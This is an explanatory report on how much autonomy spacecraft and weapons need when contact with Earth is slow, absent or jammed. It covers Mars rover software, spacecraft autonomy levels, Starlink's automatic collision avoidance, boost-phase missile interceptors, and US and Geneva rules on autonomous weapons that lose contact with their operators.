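Scientists also let rovers choose some targets. Opportunity could recognise interesting rocks during long drives and take more pictures of them. JPL developed this into AEGIS, which picks rocks for Curiosity's laser instrument according to preferences that scientists set. Perseverance also has AEGIS, and its X-ray instrument, PIXL, scans rocks point by point and measures for longer wherever the composition matches criteria from scientists. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes this as the first time a spacecraft has made a decision on another planet based on its own analysis of composition.

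When software selects which points get extra measurement time, the rover does not have to return to a spot after scientists see the first results. However, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that the extra time reveals nothing more about the points the software passed over. If the selection criteria are wrong, the data may not show it.

### Where the rovers still needed help

In 2005 Opportunity sank into a sand ripple that the team called Purgatory Dune. Freeing it took 39 sols of analysis, planning and commands from Earth. In 2009 Spirit got stuck in soft soil, and months of effort failed to free it. Ono and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that software can handle ordinary driving but not recovery from trouble.

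*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that wheel slip and soft soil can make ground hard to cross even when its shape looks safe, and proposes adding learned judgements of terrain to the existing maps of slopes and rocks. A rover's estimate of its position also becomes less certain the longer it drives, which Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes as an obstacle to full autonomy. ALR-4, the research submersible, had the same problem between satellite fixes. JPL has since enabled Perseverance to find its exact location without help by running new software on the computer that once served the rover's helicopter.

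People still change the limits within which the rover drives. During the rover's climb up and over the rim of Jezero Crater between September 2024 and December 2025, the team sent it new software and allowed more tilt and slip so that it could cope with steep, broken ground (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility*, Lamarre and Kelly (2024) accept that human oversight takes time away from driving, but say that operators, unlike current software, can recognise when they are unsure about the ground and adjust the route to allow for it.

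Work with the robotic arm depends even more on Earth. JPL's engineers check that the arm will not hit anything before they let it move. The arm worked correctly during Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock core, but the rock was so brittle that it crumbled to powder.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) propose a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for cars. The table applies their definitions to separate functions of the missions above and to two of the missions that Ono and colleagues propose.

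| Level | What the spacecraft can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Basic controllability | Enter safe mode by itself; the ground decides everything else | Perseverance's arm, freeing a rover from sand, most of the planned Uranus tour |
| 1: Ground systems assistance | Assess its own situation and report it, with almost no power to act | No clear case here |
| 2: Advanced assistance | Predict risks and propose responses, which the ground must start | No clear case here |
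| 3: Partial automation | Deal with faults and risks without approval; propose mission plans for approval | ENav and DART's final approach, for the handling of risks only |
| 4: Full automation | Make and carry out mission plans, then report them | Proposed Neptune and Triton mission |
| 5: Autonomous | Set its own mission parameters and plans, with occasional oversight | Proposed Oort cloud mission |

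Pioneer 4 does not fit any of the levels, because even Level 0 assumes that the ground can send commands. AEGIS and PIXL are also hard to classify, because they act without approval, as a Level 4 system would, but each choice covers a single measurement rather than a mission plan.

Baker and Phillips intend each level to describe a complete spacecraft, but Perseverance is difficult to classify this way. Its driving software responds to risks without approval from the ground, its arm waits for operators on Earth, and it does not propose mission plans. A single level for the whole rover would either understate the autonomy of its driving or overstate the autonomy of everything else.

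The scale measures independence but not how varied the tasks are. Baker and Phillips leave the complexity of the system, its surroundings and its goals for later work. A simple machine with one job could therefore reach a high level, and a regulator worried about general systems would learn little from the level alone. A scale from a NATO advisory group, which Baker and Phillips summarise, separates autonomous systems that learn from those that do not. That distinction matters for present planetary robots, which Ono and colleagues describe as largely preconfigured. Engineers can update them from Earth, but the robots do not adapt by themselves to fundamentally new conditions.

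Automation can also run on Earth. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) extends the scale to ground systems and notes that teams can test and correct software there much faster than on a satellite. The drives that Claude planned for Perseverance in December 2025 rank at about Level 2 on this ground scale, because the model proposed waypoints but could not send them.

### Is onboard intelligence the only way?

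Ono and colleagues note that NASA learned about Mars through 22 missions over several decades, each building on the last. A spacecraft reaches Mars in six to eight months, and a launch opportunity comes every 26 months. The journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so the same approach there would take centuries. One mission would instead have to explore a world, form hypotheses about it and test them. The researchers argue that controllers on Earth cannot direct this work well, because messages are slow and links carry little data, especially when something has gone wrong. They conclude that the "only pathway" is to "transfer the decision-making authorities from the ground operations to onboard intelligence".

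Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, makes a milder claim, that purely manual control and rigid pre-programming will be inadequate for many future missions. Flown missions support this, since no recent one relies entirely on either method, but they support the stronger claim less well.

Ono and colleagues say that ground teams commanded most past adaptations. When the main antenna of the Jupiter orbiter Galileo failed to open, engineers sent up a program to compress its data. When Deep Space 1, a NASA test spacecraft, lost the sensor it used to find its bearings from the stars, engineers turned a science camera into a replacement. Ono and colleagues cite the two cases as a warning because both teams had to work through very slow links. But both recoveries worked, and people thought of the solutions.

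Nothing can shorten the delay, but engineers can compensate for a low data rate with onboard intelligence, or raise the rate itself. New radio software doubled the rate at which Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter relays data from the surface, and the JPL study estimates that varying the transmission rate during each session could return up to 50 per cent more data from Uranus.

#### What waiting can and cannot do

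On 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode. Round-trip communication took nine hours, but the team found the cause, restored the spacecraft and resumed observations on 7 July. For the flyby itself, the team had already changed the fault rules so that the software would try to correct any problem and return to the planned sequence, since the encounter would be over before help could arrive.

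Opportunity could wait much longer. Thirty-nine sols is about 960 hours, enough for nearly 1,300 round-trip exchanges at the longest Mars delay if the link had always been open. Most of that time went into working out what to do, so faster communication would hardly have helped.

A spacecraft flying past its target may not have time to wait for instructions from Earth. Ono and colleagues imagine a spacecraft near Neptune that spots a plume erupting from the moon Triton. Suppose it cannot locate the plume precisely enough to aim for it until six hours before closest approach. At Neptune's average distance, a message and its reply take 8.3 hours, so no ground team could correct the course in time. The spacecraft's software would have to confirm the plume, calculate a manoeuvre, check it against safety rules and fire the engines.

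Scientists would have time to plan the next flyby, because a spacecraft orbiting Neptune would normally meet Triton again days or weeks later and, according to the paper, plumes could last for many months. They could study the pictures and choose which plume to visit, leaving the spacecraft to make only the final corrections itself. Similarly, after Cassini found a plume at Saturn's moon Enceladus, its operators sent it through the plume several times.

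Ono and colleagues concede that a Neptune and Triton mission "could theoretically be performed without onboard adaptability". They expect that a mission without it would guarantee fewer passes through plumes, aim its probes less precisely and return markedly less data. That is a serious loss with no follow-up mission for decades, but scientists could reasonably accept a smaller scientific return in exchange for a spacecraft that behaves more predictably.

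The paper also suggests including branches in mission plans, so that a spacecraft makes one measurement if it finds a certain feature and another if it does not. It acknowledges that nobody can list every case in advance, which is true of places no spacecraft has visited. But onboard intelligence cannot make up for every surprise either. Cassini could analyse only light molecules in the Enceladus plume, because its designers had no reason to expect anything more interesting there, and no software could have given it a different instrument. The paper therefore recommends hardware that software can reconfigure.

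The case for autonomy is much stronger farther from Earth. The inner edge of the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies around the Sun, may lie 2,000 AU away. A signal would take 23 days to get there and back, so a spacecraft passing an object there would have to choose its own measurements. For a probe at another star, the round trip would take years.

On the Moon, the reasons for autonomy have little to do with signal delay. Endurance, a proposed lunar rover, would drive 2,000 kilometres in four years at about one kilometre per hour. It would move only 70 centimetres in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) nevertheless rules out driving it from Earth, mainly because of the speed it needs and the shortage of relay satellites. More relays would solve part of that problem but add cost.

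Operators would still have work to do if spacecraft made more of their own decisions. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), which studies an imaginary mission to Neptune and Triton, finds that the conditions that make autonomy attractive also make the mission very hard to operate. Its team designed new tools for the people who instruct the spacecraft and those who interpret what it sends back.

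Autonomous software is harder to test on a flyby, because it has to work the first time. On a slow mission, such as a rover's, Ono and colleagues expect that engineers could try out some abilities and fix them as they go. On a mission with several flybys of Triton, operators could let the software calculate its corrections during the first one without carrying them out, and compare the results with their own.

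## Satellites near Earth: gaps, jamming and short decision times

In communication with most satellites, the operator is by far the slowest part. A radio signal from a satellite 550 kilometres up reaches the ground directly below in less than two thousandths of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light.

| Spacecraft | Signal path | One way | Question and answer |
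|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, overhead | 550 km | 0.002 s | 0.004 s |
| Low orbit, near the horizon | 2,700 km | 0.009 s | 0.018 s |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.12 s | 0.24 s |
| Near side of the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |

A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the equator, and a signal can travel there and back in about the time a person takes to react. The round trip to the Moon takes ten times longer, yet in the early 1970s Soviet operators on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers across its surface using television pictures. They drove slowly, but the rovers did not have to choose their own path.

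### Why the link drops

A ground station can reach a satellite only while the satellite is above its horizon. At 550 kilometres, a satellite circles Earth in about 95 minutes and crosses a station's sky in 12 minutes at most. If the antenna needs it at least ten degrees above the horizon, the longest pass is under eight minutes. Averaged over the whole globe, the share of time that a station can see the satellite is

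*f* = *h* / 2(*R* + *h*)

where *h* is the satellite's altitude and *R* is Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 550 kilometres this gives 4 per cent, or 57 minutes a day, though the true figure depends on the station's latitude and the satellite's orbit. Continuous contact would take at least 26 stations even if their areas fitted together without overlap, and most of those sites would be in the sea.

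Satellites also have to share antennas. More than 10,000 satellites in SpaceX's Starlink internet network fly at roughly this height, so an average site has about 400 of them above its horizon at once. A dish follows one satellite at a time, so operators have to book turns.

The Moon blocks radio signals. A spacecraft circling it 100 kilometres up can lose contact with Earth for about 46 minutes of each two-hour orbit, and a lander on the far side can never contact Earth directly.

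An opponent can also jam the link. Radio power falls with the square of distance, and a jammer 36 kilometres from a station listening to a geostationary satellite is a thousand times nearer than the satellite, so it needs only a millionth of the power for its signal to arrive equally strong. The station's dish removes much of that advantage, because it is far more sensitive in the direction it points. A single jammer on the ground can interfere with a satellite in low orbit at 550 kilometres only while the satellite is above its horizon, which is at most 12 minutes per pass. An opponent who wants to block the link for longer needs jammers in many places or close to each ground station.

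### What it costs to stay in touch

Two relay satellites in geostationary orbit, on opposite sides of Earth, could together keep a satellite at 550 kilometres in view throughout its orbit. Sending a message through a relay and getting a reply would take about half a second. The signal would also have to travel some 35,000 kilometres to the relay, compared with at most 2,700 to a ground station. With the same antennas it would arrive about 170 times weaker, so the satellite would need a bigger antenna or more power, or would have to send data more slowly.

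Satellites in low orbit can instead relay a message to one another until it reaches one above a ground station. SpaceX fits its newer Starlink satellites with lasers for this. Halfway round the world at that height is 21,700 kilometres, which light covers in 0.07 seconds. A laser beam is also narrow, so a jammer would have to be almost inside it. But the network needs many satellites. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) cites a plan for 12,000 Starlink satellites at about $10 billion, including launch. The owner of a single satellite would rather rent capacity on such a network than build one.

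One well-placed relay satellite can provide contact with the Moon's far side. China launched Queqiao for that purpose in 2018, before its Chang'e 4 lander touched down there. The longer signal path raises the round-trip time to about 3.4 seconds, and the lander depends on the relay for contact with Earth.

Operators with enough money can therefore close most of these gaps. Relays also help against jamming, because operators can send commands from a station far from the jammer, but an opponent may attack the relays too.

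### Collision avoidance

Starlink's collision avoidance is the main civilian example of satellites acting without approval, and it has little to do with lost contact. The software moves a satellite by itself when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, according to *Starlinki tehiskaaslased peavad pea iga nädal ohtude eest põiklema*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. This function ranks at Level 3 on Baker and Phillips's scale, alongside the Perseverance rover's driving software.

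SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months.

| Six months to | Collision-avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* gives the first count. The count then jumped by more than the danger grew, because SpaceX also lowered the collision risk at which its satellites move, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. De Selding also reported the third count. In its latest filing, SpaceX (2026) gives the usual industry threshold as 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher than its own.

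The latest total works out at one manoeuvre every 76 seconds across the fleet, though each satellite moved only about once every eight to ten days. The US military squadron that checks operators' predicted orbits for close approaches does so every eight hours, so a person could review almost any single case. Reviewing them all, at half an hour per manoeuvre, would take SpaceX about 70 analysts a day working eight-hour shifts, plus others for the alerts that did not lead to a manoeuvre.

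That workload will grow faster than the fleet. Among *n* satellites there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the pairs. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, makes this point in CDR.cz's *355 tisíc úhybných manévrů za rok. Starlink ukazuje, jak přeplněný je vesmír*. He adds that satellites sometimes dodge when there is practically no danger, because nobody can predict exactly how much the upper atmosphere will slow them. Each needless dodge uses fuel and shortens the satellite's life.

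#### What operators still decide

SpaceX's staff chose the threshold, and a less cautious one would mean fewer manoeuvres. They also agree in advance with other operators on who should move. When another company's satellite is crossing Starlink's altitudes, its operator typically takes responsibility well before a possible collision, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. The operators don't have to contact each other for each encounter, and Starlink can still dodge if the first operator fails to act. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months.

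The software cannot account for some risks because it depends on other operators publishing accurate predictions of where their satellites will be. SpaceX complains that many publish nothing, that others announce manoeuvres too late, and that a few files show satellites in stable orbits following physically impossible paths. It regards missing orbit data as the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). The military can also take between a day and several weeks to catalogue newly launched satellites.

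Operators can disagree about the facts of an encounter. According to TechRider.ro's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*, SpaceX reported that a spacecraft belonging to the Japanese company Astroscale had manoeuvred unannounced, and Astroscale replied that it had given notice. More autonomy on either spacecraft would not have settled whether the notice reached the right people.

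In December 2025 a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025*. Three weeks later SpaceX said it would lower more than 4,000 satellites from about 550 to 480 kilometres for safety. This decision, made by people for the whole fleet, will change how many encounters the software has to handle.

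Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, estimates that a collision risk of about one in a million remains after each manoeuvre, and expects Starlink to make more than a million manoeuvres a year by around 2030. Those figures imply about one collision a year. The estimate is probably too high, since Starlink already manoeuvres when the risk is below one in a million, but small risks add up over that many manoeuvres. Lewis would rather keep large networks at separate altitudes. Separation matters more as China builds a rival network, because two fleets that both manoeuvre automatically could steer into each other unless their operators have agreed on rules.

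### Shooting down missiles from orbit

Missile interception leaves much less time. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome, which would put interceptors in orbit to strike missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning, as Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test* reports that 12 companies had cleared the first of four tests by August 2026. The Pentagon aims to demonstrate the interceptors in orbit by 2028 but has not decided whether to buy them.

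The American Physical Society studied what such a system would need against two North Korean missiles. Sensors must first detect the launch and track the missile long enough to aim. The interceptor must then reach the missile before it is going fast enough to hit its target. Any time the interceptor does not need for its flight is available for a decision.

| | Liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 | Solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 |
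|---|---|---|
| Earliest moment to fire | 65 s after launch | 45 s after launch |
| Latest useful hit | 285 s | 165 s |
| Left for deciding and flying | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed against ten missiles, no time to decide | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The same with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These deadlines leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. Protecting them would cut the time available for the first missile by another 10 to 25 seconds and for the second by another 10 to 20.

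Thousands of interceptors are necessary because they keep moving round Earth, and only those near the launch can get there in time. The area that each can cover grows with the square of its reach. An interceptor accelerating at ten times gravity to 4 kilometres per second loses about 20 seconds compared with one that starts at full speed. If *F* is the time left for deciding and flying, a decision time of *d* seconds multiplies the number of interceptors needed by roughly

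((*F* − 20) / (*F* − 20 − *d*))²

For a decision time of 30 seconds, this gives a ratio of 1.4 for the liquid-fuelled missile and 2.0 for the solid-fuelled one, close to the 1.4 and 2.25 in the society's estimates. A decision time of one minute would double the constellation needed against the liquid-fuelled missile and multiply the one needed against the solid-fuelled missile by about six. Beyond 100 seconds, no number of interceptors would be enough against the solid-fuelled missile.

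More interceptors can therefore buy time to decide, within limits. The society estimates that a 400-interceptor system would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, the 1,500 extra interceptors needed to allow 30 seconds for a decision against ten Hwasong-15s would cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion, or at least $1 billion per second. The society notes that cheaper launches could cut these costs by a factor of ten or more, though a weapon that must work the first time might not get the full saving.

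Even a half-second relay would use up little of this time, but the 30 seconds may not be enough anyway. In *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026), a conference abstract, the physicist who chaired the society's study estimates that a system would usually need 30 seconds or more just to tell whether a rocket is a missile on an attack path. He warns that so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake.

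#### Decisions before the launch

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and which targets the system may then engage on its own. They want officials to write these rules in advance and practise them.

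Those rules could cover much of the decision. Commanders could keep the interceptors switched off except in a crisis, limit them to launches from named areas, cap the number that may fire, and exclude space launches that other countries have announced. They would also have to decide whether to accept the risk that a warhead survives the hit and lands short of its target, in China, Russia or Canada. But a surprise attack could come while the interceptors are switched off, and leaving them on makes a mistaken shot possible every day.

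Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's missile warnings as a model because software can send them within seconds under rules written beforehand. The comparison supports writing rules in advance but understates the stakes, since a false warning sends people to a shelter, while a false interception could destroy another country's satellite launch, perhaps with a crew aboard.

The time pressure also comes from choosing to strike early. After the boost phase, a warhead from North Korea coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes, which gives people far longer to decide. But decoys can coast alongside it, and the defence may not know which object to hit. Supporters of boost-phase interception therefore have a sound reason to strike early, even though it leaves much less time to decide.

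### How much of the military case is physics

An article in The Space Review claims that live human control in orbit eventually becomes "physically impossible", and this is true of some encounters. Two satellites meeting head-on approach each other at about 15 kilometres per second. If one detects the other 1,000 kilometres away, it has 67 seconds, and an operator already watching could still order a dodge through a relay. If it detects the other at 50 kilometres, it has about three seconds, and only software can react. Whether a human can make the decision therefore depends on how early the sensors detect the threat. In either case, dodging commits a military to far less than firing a weapon would.

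Signal delay is almost no reason to make weapons near Earth autonomous. Controllers lose contact when a satellite passes below the horizon, but relays can restore it at extra cost. An opponent can also jam the signal. A satellite that loses contact can hold its fire under rules set beforehand, although a commander may then lose the use of the weapon when it matters most.

The number of missiles matters more. A person might approve one shot, but nobody could assign interceptors to hundreds of missiles in the seconds available. An opponent partly controls that number, and can also leave the defence even less time by choosing solid fuel or shortening the boost phase further.

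Speed is the strongest part of the case for autonomy. Boost-phase interceptors must reach a missile while its rocket is still burning, so for some shots people can decide only beforehand. This deadline has little to do with being in space. The American Physical Society finds that interceptors launched from a crewed ship off North Korea to stop a Hwasong-15 heading for the US East Coast would also have to fire with no time for a decision.

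## What weapons rules say about lost contact

Under the 1907 Hague convention, a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the crew that laid it stops controlling it. Newer rules on autonomous weapons seldom address lost contact so directly. They mostly require people to keep control of a weapon, and people who cannot reach it must exercise that control before they send it out. How much they can settle in advance depends on the details of a 2012 US policy, which the Defense Department rewrote in 2023, and of a set of elements that governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026 for a possible agreement.

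### The US directive

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the department and its forces, but no other country. A June 2026 memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether a new version has come out, so this section describes the 2023 rules.

The directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, from homing missiles to armed uncrewed vehicles. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover survey vehicles such as Ran, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines, including ones like CAPTOR, which launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The directive would apply if a navy put the same torpedo and listening equipment into a mobile vehicle. A vehicle that swam to its position and then lay on the seabed for months would be harder to classify, because the directive's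 glossary does not define a mine.

For weapons within its scope, the closest provision to a rule on lost contact covers attacks that exceed their intended limits. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, so a weapon that has lost contact with its operator can comply only by ending the engagement.

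This rule covers an attack that has begun but barely addresses the days of patrolling beforehand, because the directive's definitions treat an engagement as the use of force against a target. The directive also sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon could comply while hunting across half an ocean for a month, if its commander intended that. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a time limit but no limit on area. It was firmer about testing, which had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way.

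Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before the forces receive the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that attack objects rather than people, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. To qualify, these weapons must have an operator who supervises them and can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A submerged vehicle that nobody can contact has no such supervisor, so even a torpedo it carried only to defend itself would need the senior approvals.

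### The sentence on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. If an operator approved an attack on one truck and an opponent then jammed the link to the drone, the drone could still attack that truck but could not select and attack another.

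The 2023 text does not contain this sentence, but other provisions have much the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to act as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it would need senior approval.

The change matters more for a drone that starts choosing targets when nobody intended it to, for example because of a software fault. The Department of Defense's current text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which leaves room for judgement. Under the 2012 sentence, a design either passed or failed,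 because testers could cut the link and see whether the weapon picked a new target.

Neither version banned weapons that choose targets after losing contact. The 2012 sentence applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. A military service that wanted an autonomous weapon could seek senior approval, as it can now.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for a total of 30 days to write the elements of an instrument, leaving its legal status open. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. It adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after the chair proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the adoption in the early hours of Saturday. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office,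 lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

In den Bosch summarised it a week later at a preparatory meeting, automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to it. They require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

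Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text at the end. The final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, and the design and development of weapons. Of these, predictability and reliability matter most for weapons out of contact, because their operators have to rely entirely on what they knew at launch.

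Another paragraph, number 32 in the July draft, probably still covers some of that concern. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. On the last day of the talks, Turkey's delegate still listed the paragraph among those worded as obligations.

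#### The December draft

An earlier draft has more practical detail. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which takes its name from the initials of the expert group and its subject, dates from 18 December 2025. Governments changed parts of it over the following nine months, so it indicates what they were considering and should not be quoted as the agreed rule. Under this draft, states "should" take measures including these:

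- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically;
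- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These are largely mission limits, which the operators of research vehicles already set before each dive.

The draft's "and/or" can be read as "or", which would let an armed underwater vehicle comply with only an internal timer. If the draft had required both timely deactivation and an automatic mechanism, the vehicle would have needed a link through which someone could switch it off, and a long silent dive would have broken the rule. The draft does not specify when each reading applies, so a government could choose the timer even where a link was available.

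According to the Red Cross paper, the July draft had four lettered measures on human control, down from five in the December draft. The restriction on targets was among the provisions removed. Turkey's statement on the last day refers to paragraph 36D in connection with "mission parameters", so the final report probably still has a rule against the weapon changing them by itself. It is less certain that the report also keeps all four limits. In den Bosch mentioned only that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement.

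#### Capable of, or intended for

Before the group adopted its report, its chair, In den Bosch, put his reading of the definition on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system is "capable of" doing, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on the purpose of the design. On his reading, a vehicle that asks for permission whenever it has a link, but could select a target without one, would be an autonomous weapon even if its navy never planned to use that ability. The US directive, by contrast, relies on intention in several places.

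The two texts are closer on target selection. In den Bosch takes a "specific group of targets" to be one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and leave the weapon to find members of it, the definition covers the weapon. The US directive similarly treats a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a model of tank or aircraft, as a specific target group. A person can therefore still choose the target when the order is to attack a named flotilla, but the vehicle chooses when the order is to attack any submarine of a certain class.

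### Control before launch or throughout

In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could instead exercise indirect control before the weapon begins to select one. The question is recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The drafters' phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows either answer.

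On the last day of the 2026 session, Turkey's delegate said Turkey did not understand the text as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also took paragraph 36D to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. The delegate added that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

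These are one government's views and do not change what the others agreed, but any state that wants to operate armed vehicles out of contact could adopt the same reading. That reading is plausible because the December draft does not explicitly require constant control and treats limits set in advance as a way to exercise control. Requiring constant control would also make most influence mines unlawful, including Turkey's own Malaman, and governments have shown no wish to do that.

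At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide on the "specific forms and methods". A navy could then count almost any instruction given before launch as control, even one as loose as "attack submarines".

#### The Red Cross's additions

The Red Cross wanted governments to adopt the July draft with two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This would rule out an underwater vehicle that targeted divers, but probably not one that targeted crewed submarines by recognising their hulls.

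The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and missiles. A civilian object, such as a merchant ship, can become a lawful target through its use, but may stop being one when that use ends. The paper's example is a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. The December draft had restricted weapons to "military objects", which the Red Cross treats as the same limit.

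The second addition is especially relevant to lost contact, because the longer a weapon is out of contact, the more likely an object's status has changed. A merchant ship that was carrying arms on the day a vehicle dived may have delivered them a week later, whereas a warship's status does not change in this way. The adopted report seems to include neither addition, since after the November conference the organisation was still asking for a ban on weapons that directly target people.

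### The decision to go on until 2028

Governments took up the report at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop the plan.

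The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. The goal is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding instrument is still possible. The Red Cross regretted that governments had not started negotiating one.

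Until then, the Geneva elements carry political weight at most. A navy would not break any treaty merely by ignoring them, though it would still be subject to humanitarian law and to the rules on mines and torpedoes. The US directive has more immediate force within the United States, but the department that wrote it can change it, as it did when it removed the 2012 sentence.

### Ten days without contact

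Suppose a navy at war sends out an uncrewed underwater vehicle with two torpedoes. Its orders are to patrol a square of sea 100 kilometres on each side, attack enemy submarines it finds there, and go to a meeting point after ten days. During those ten days it sends and receives nothing. At 4 knots, Ran's cruising speed, it would travel about 1,800 kilometres.

The navy could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing the target before the dive. If an operator picked a particular ship in harbour, the US directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous, provided it had no mode for choosing others. This works for targets that stay put. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be 2,200 kilometres away after ten days, so a vehicle sent to patrol for submarines has to select its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive and on the Geneva chair's reading.

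| Requirement | Source | Can the operators meet it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by senior officials | US directive | Yes |
| End an attack that overruns, or ask an operator | US directive | Yes, by ending it |
| Supervision by an operator, which can remove the need for senior approval | US directive | No |
| Limits on duration and number of attacks | December draft | Yes |
| Limit on area | December draft | Yes, if navigation is accurate enough |
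| Limit on types of target | December draft | Yes, but the vehicle applies it alone |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | December draft | Yes |
| Deactivation by a person in time | December draft | No |
| Automatic deactivation | December draft | Yes |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | December draft | Only in some waters |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Red Cross proposal | Yes, if the target list contains only warships |

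A clock and a counter are enough to meet several of these requirements. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses only seconds in ten days, and a vehicle with two torpedoes cannot attack more than twice. Others depend on things the operators cannot fully know at launch.

#### Staying inside the area

On its first long leg, the research vehicle ALR-4 missed its target by at most 1 per cent of the distance it had travelled. If the armed vehicle's error grew at that rate, it could reach 18 kilometres by the tenth day. To be sure the vehicle stayed inside the square, its operators would have to confine it to an inner square 64 kilometres on each side, or 41 per cent of the area. This margin may be larger than necessary, because errors on outward and return legs partly cancel.

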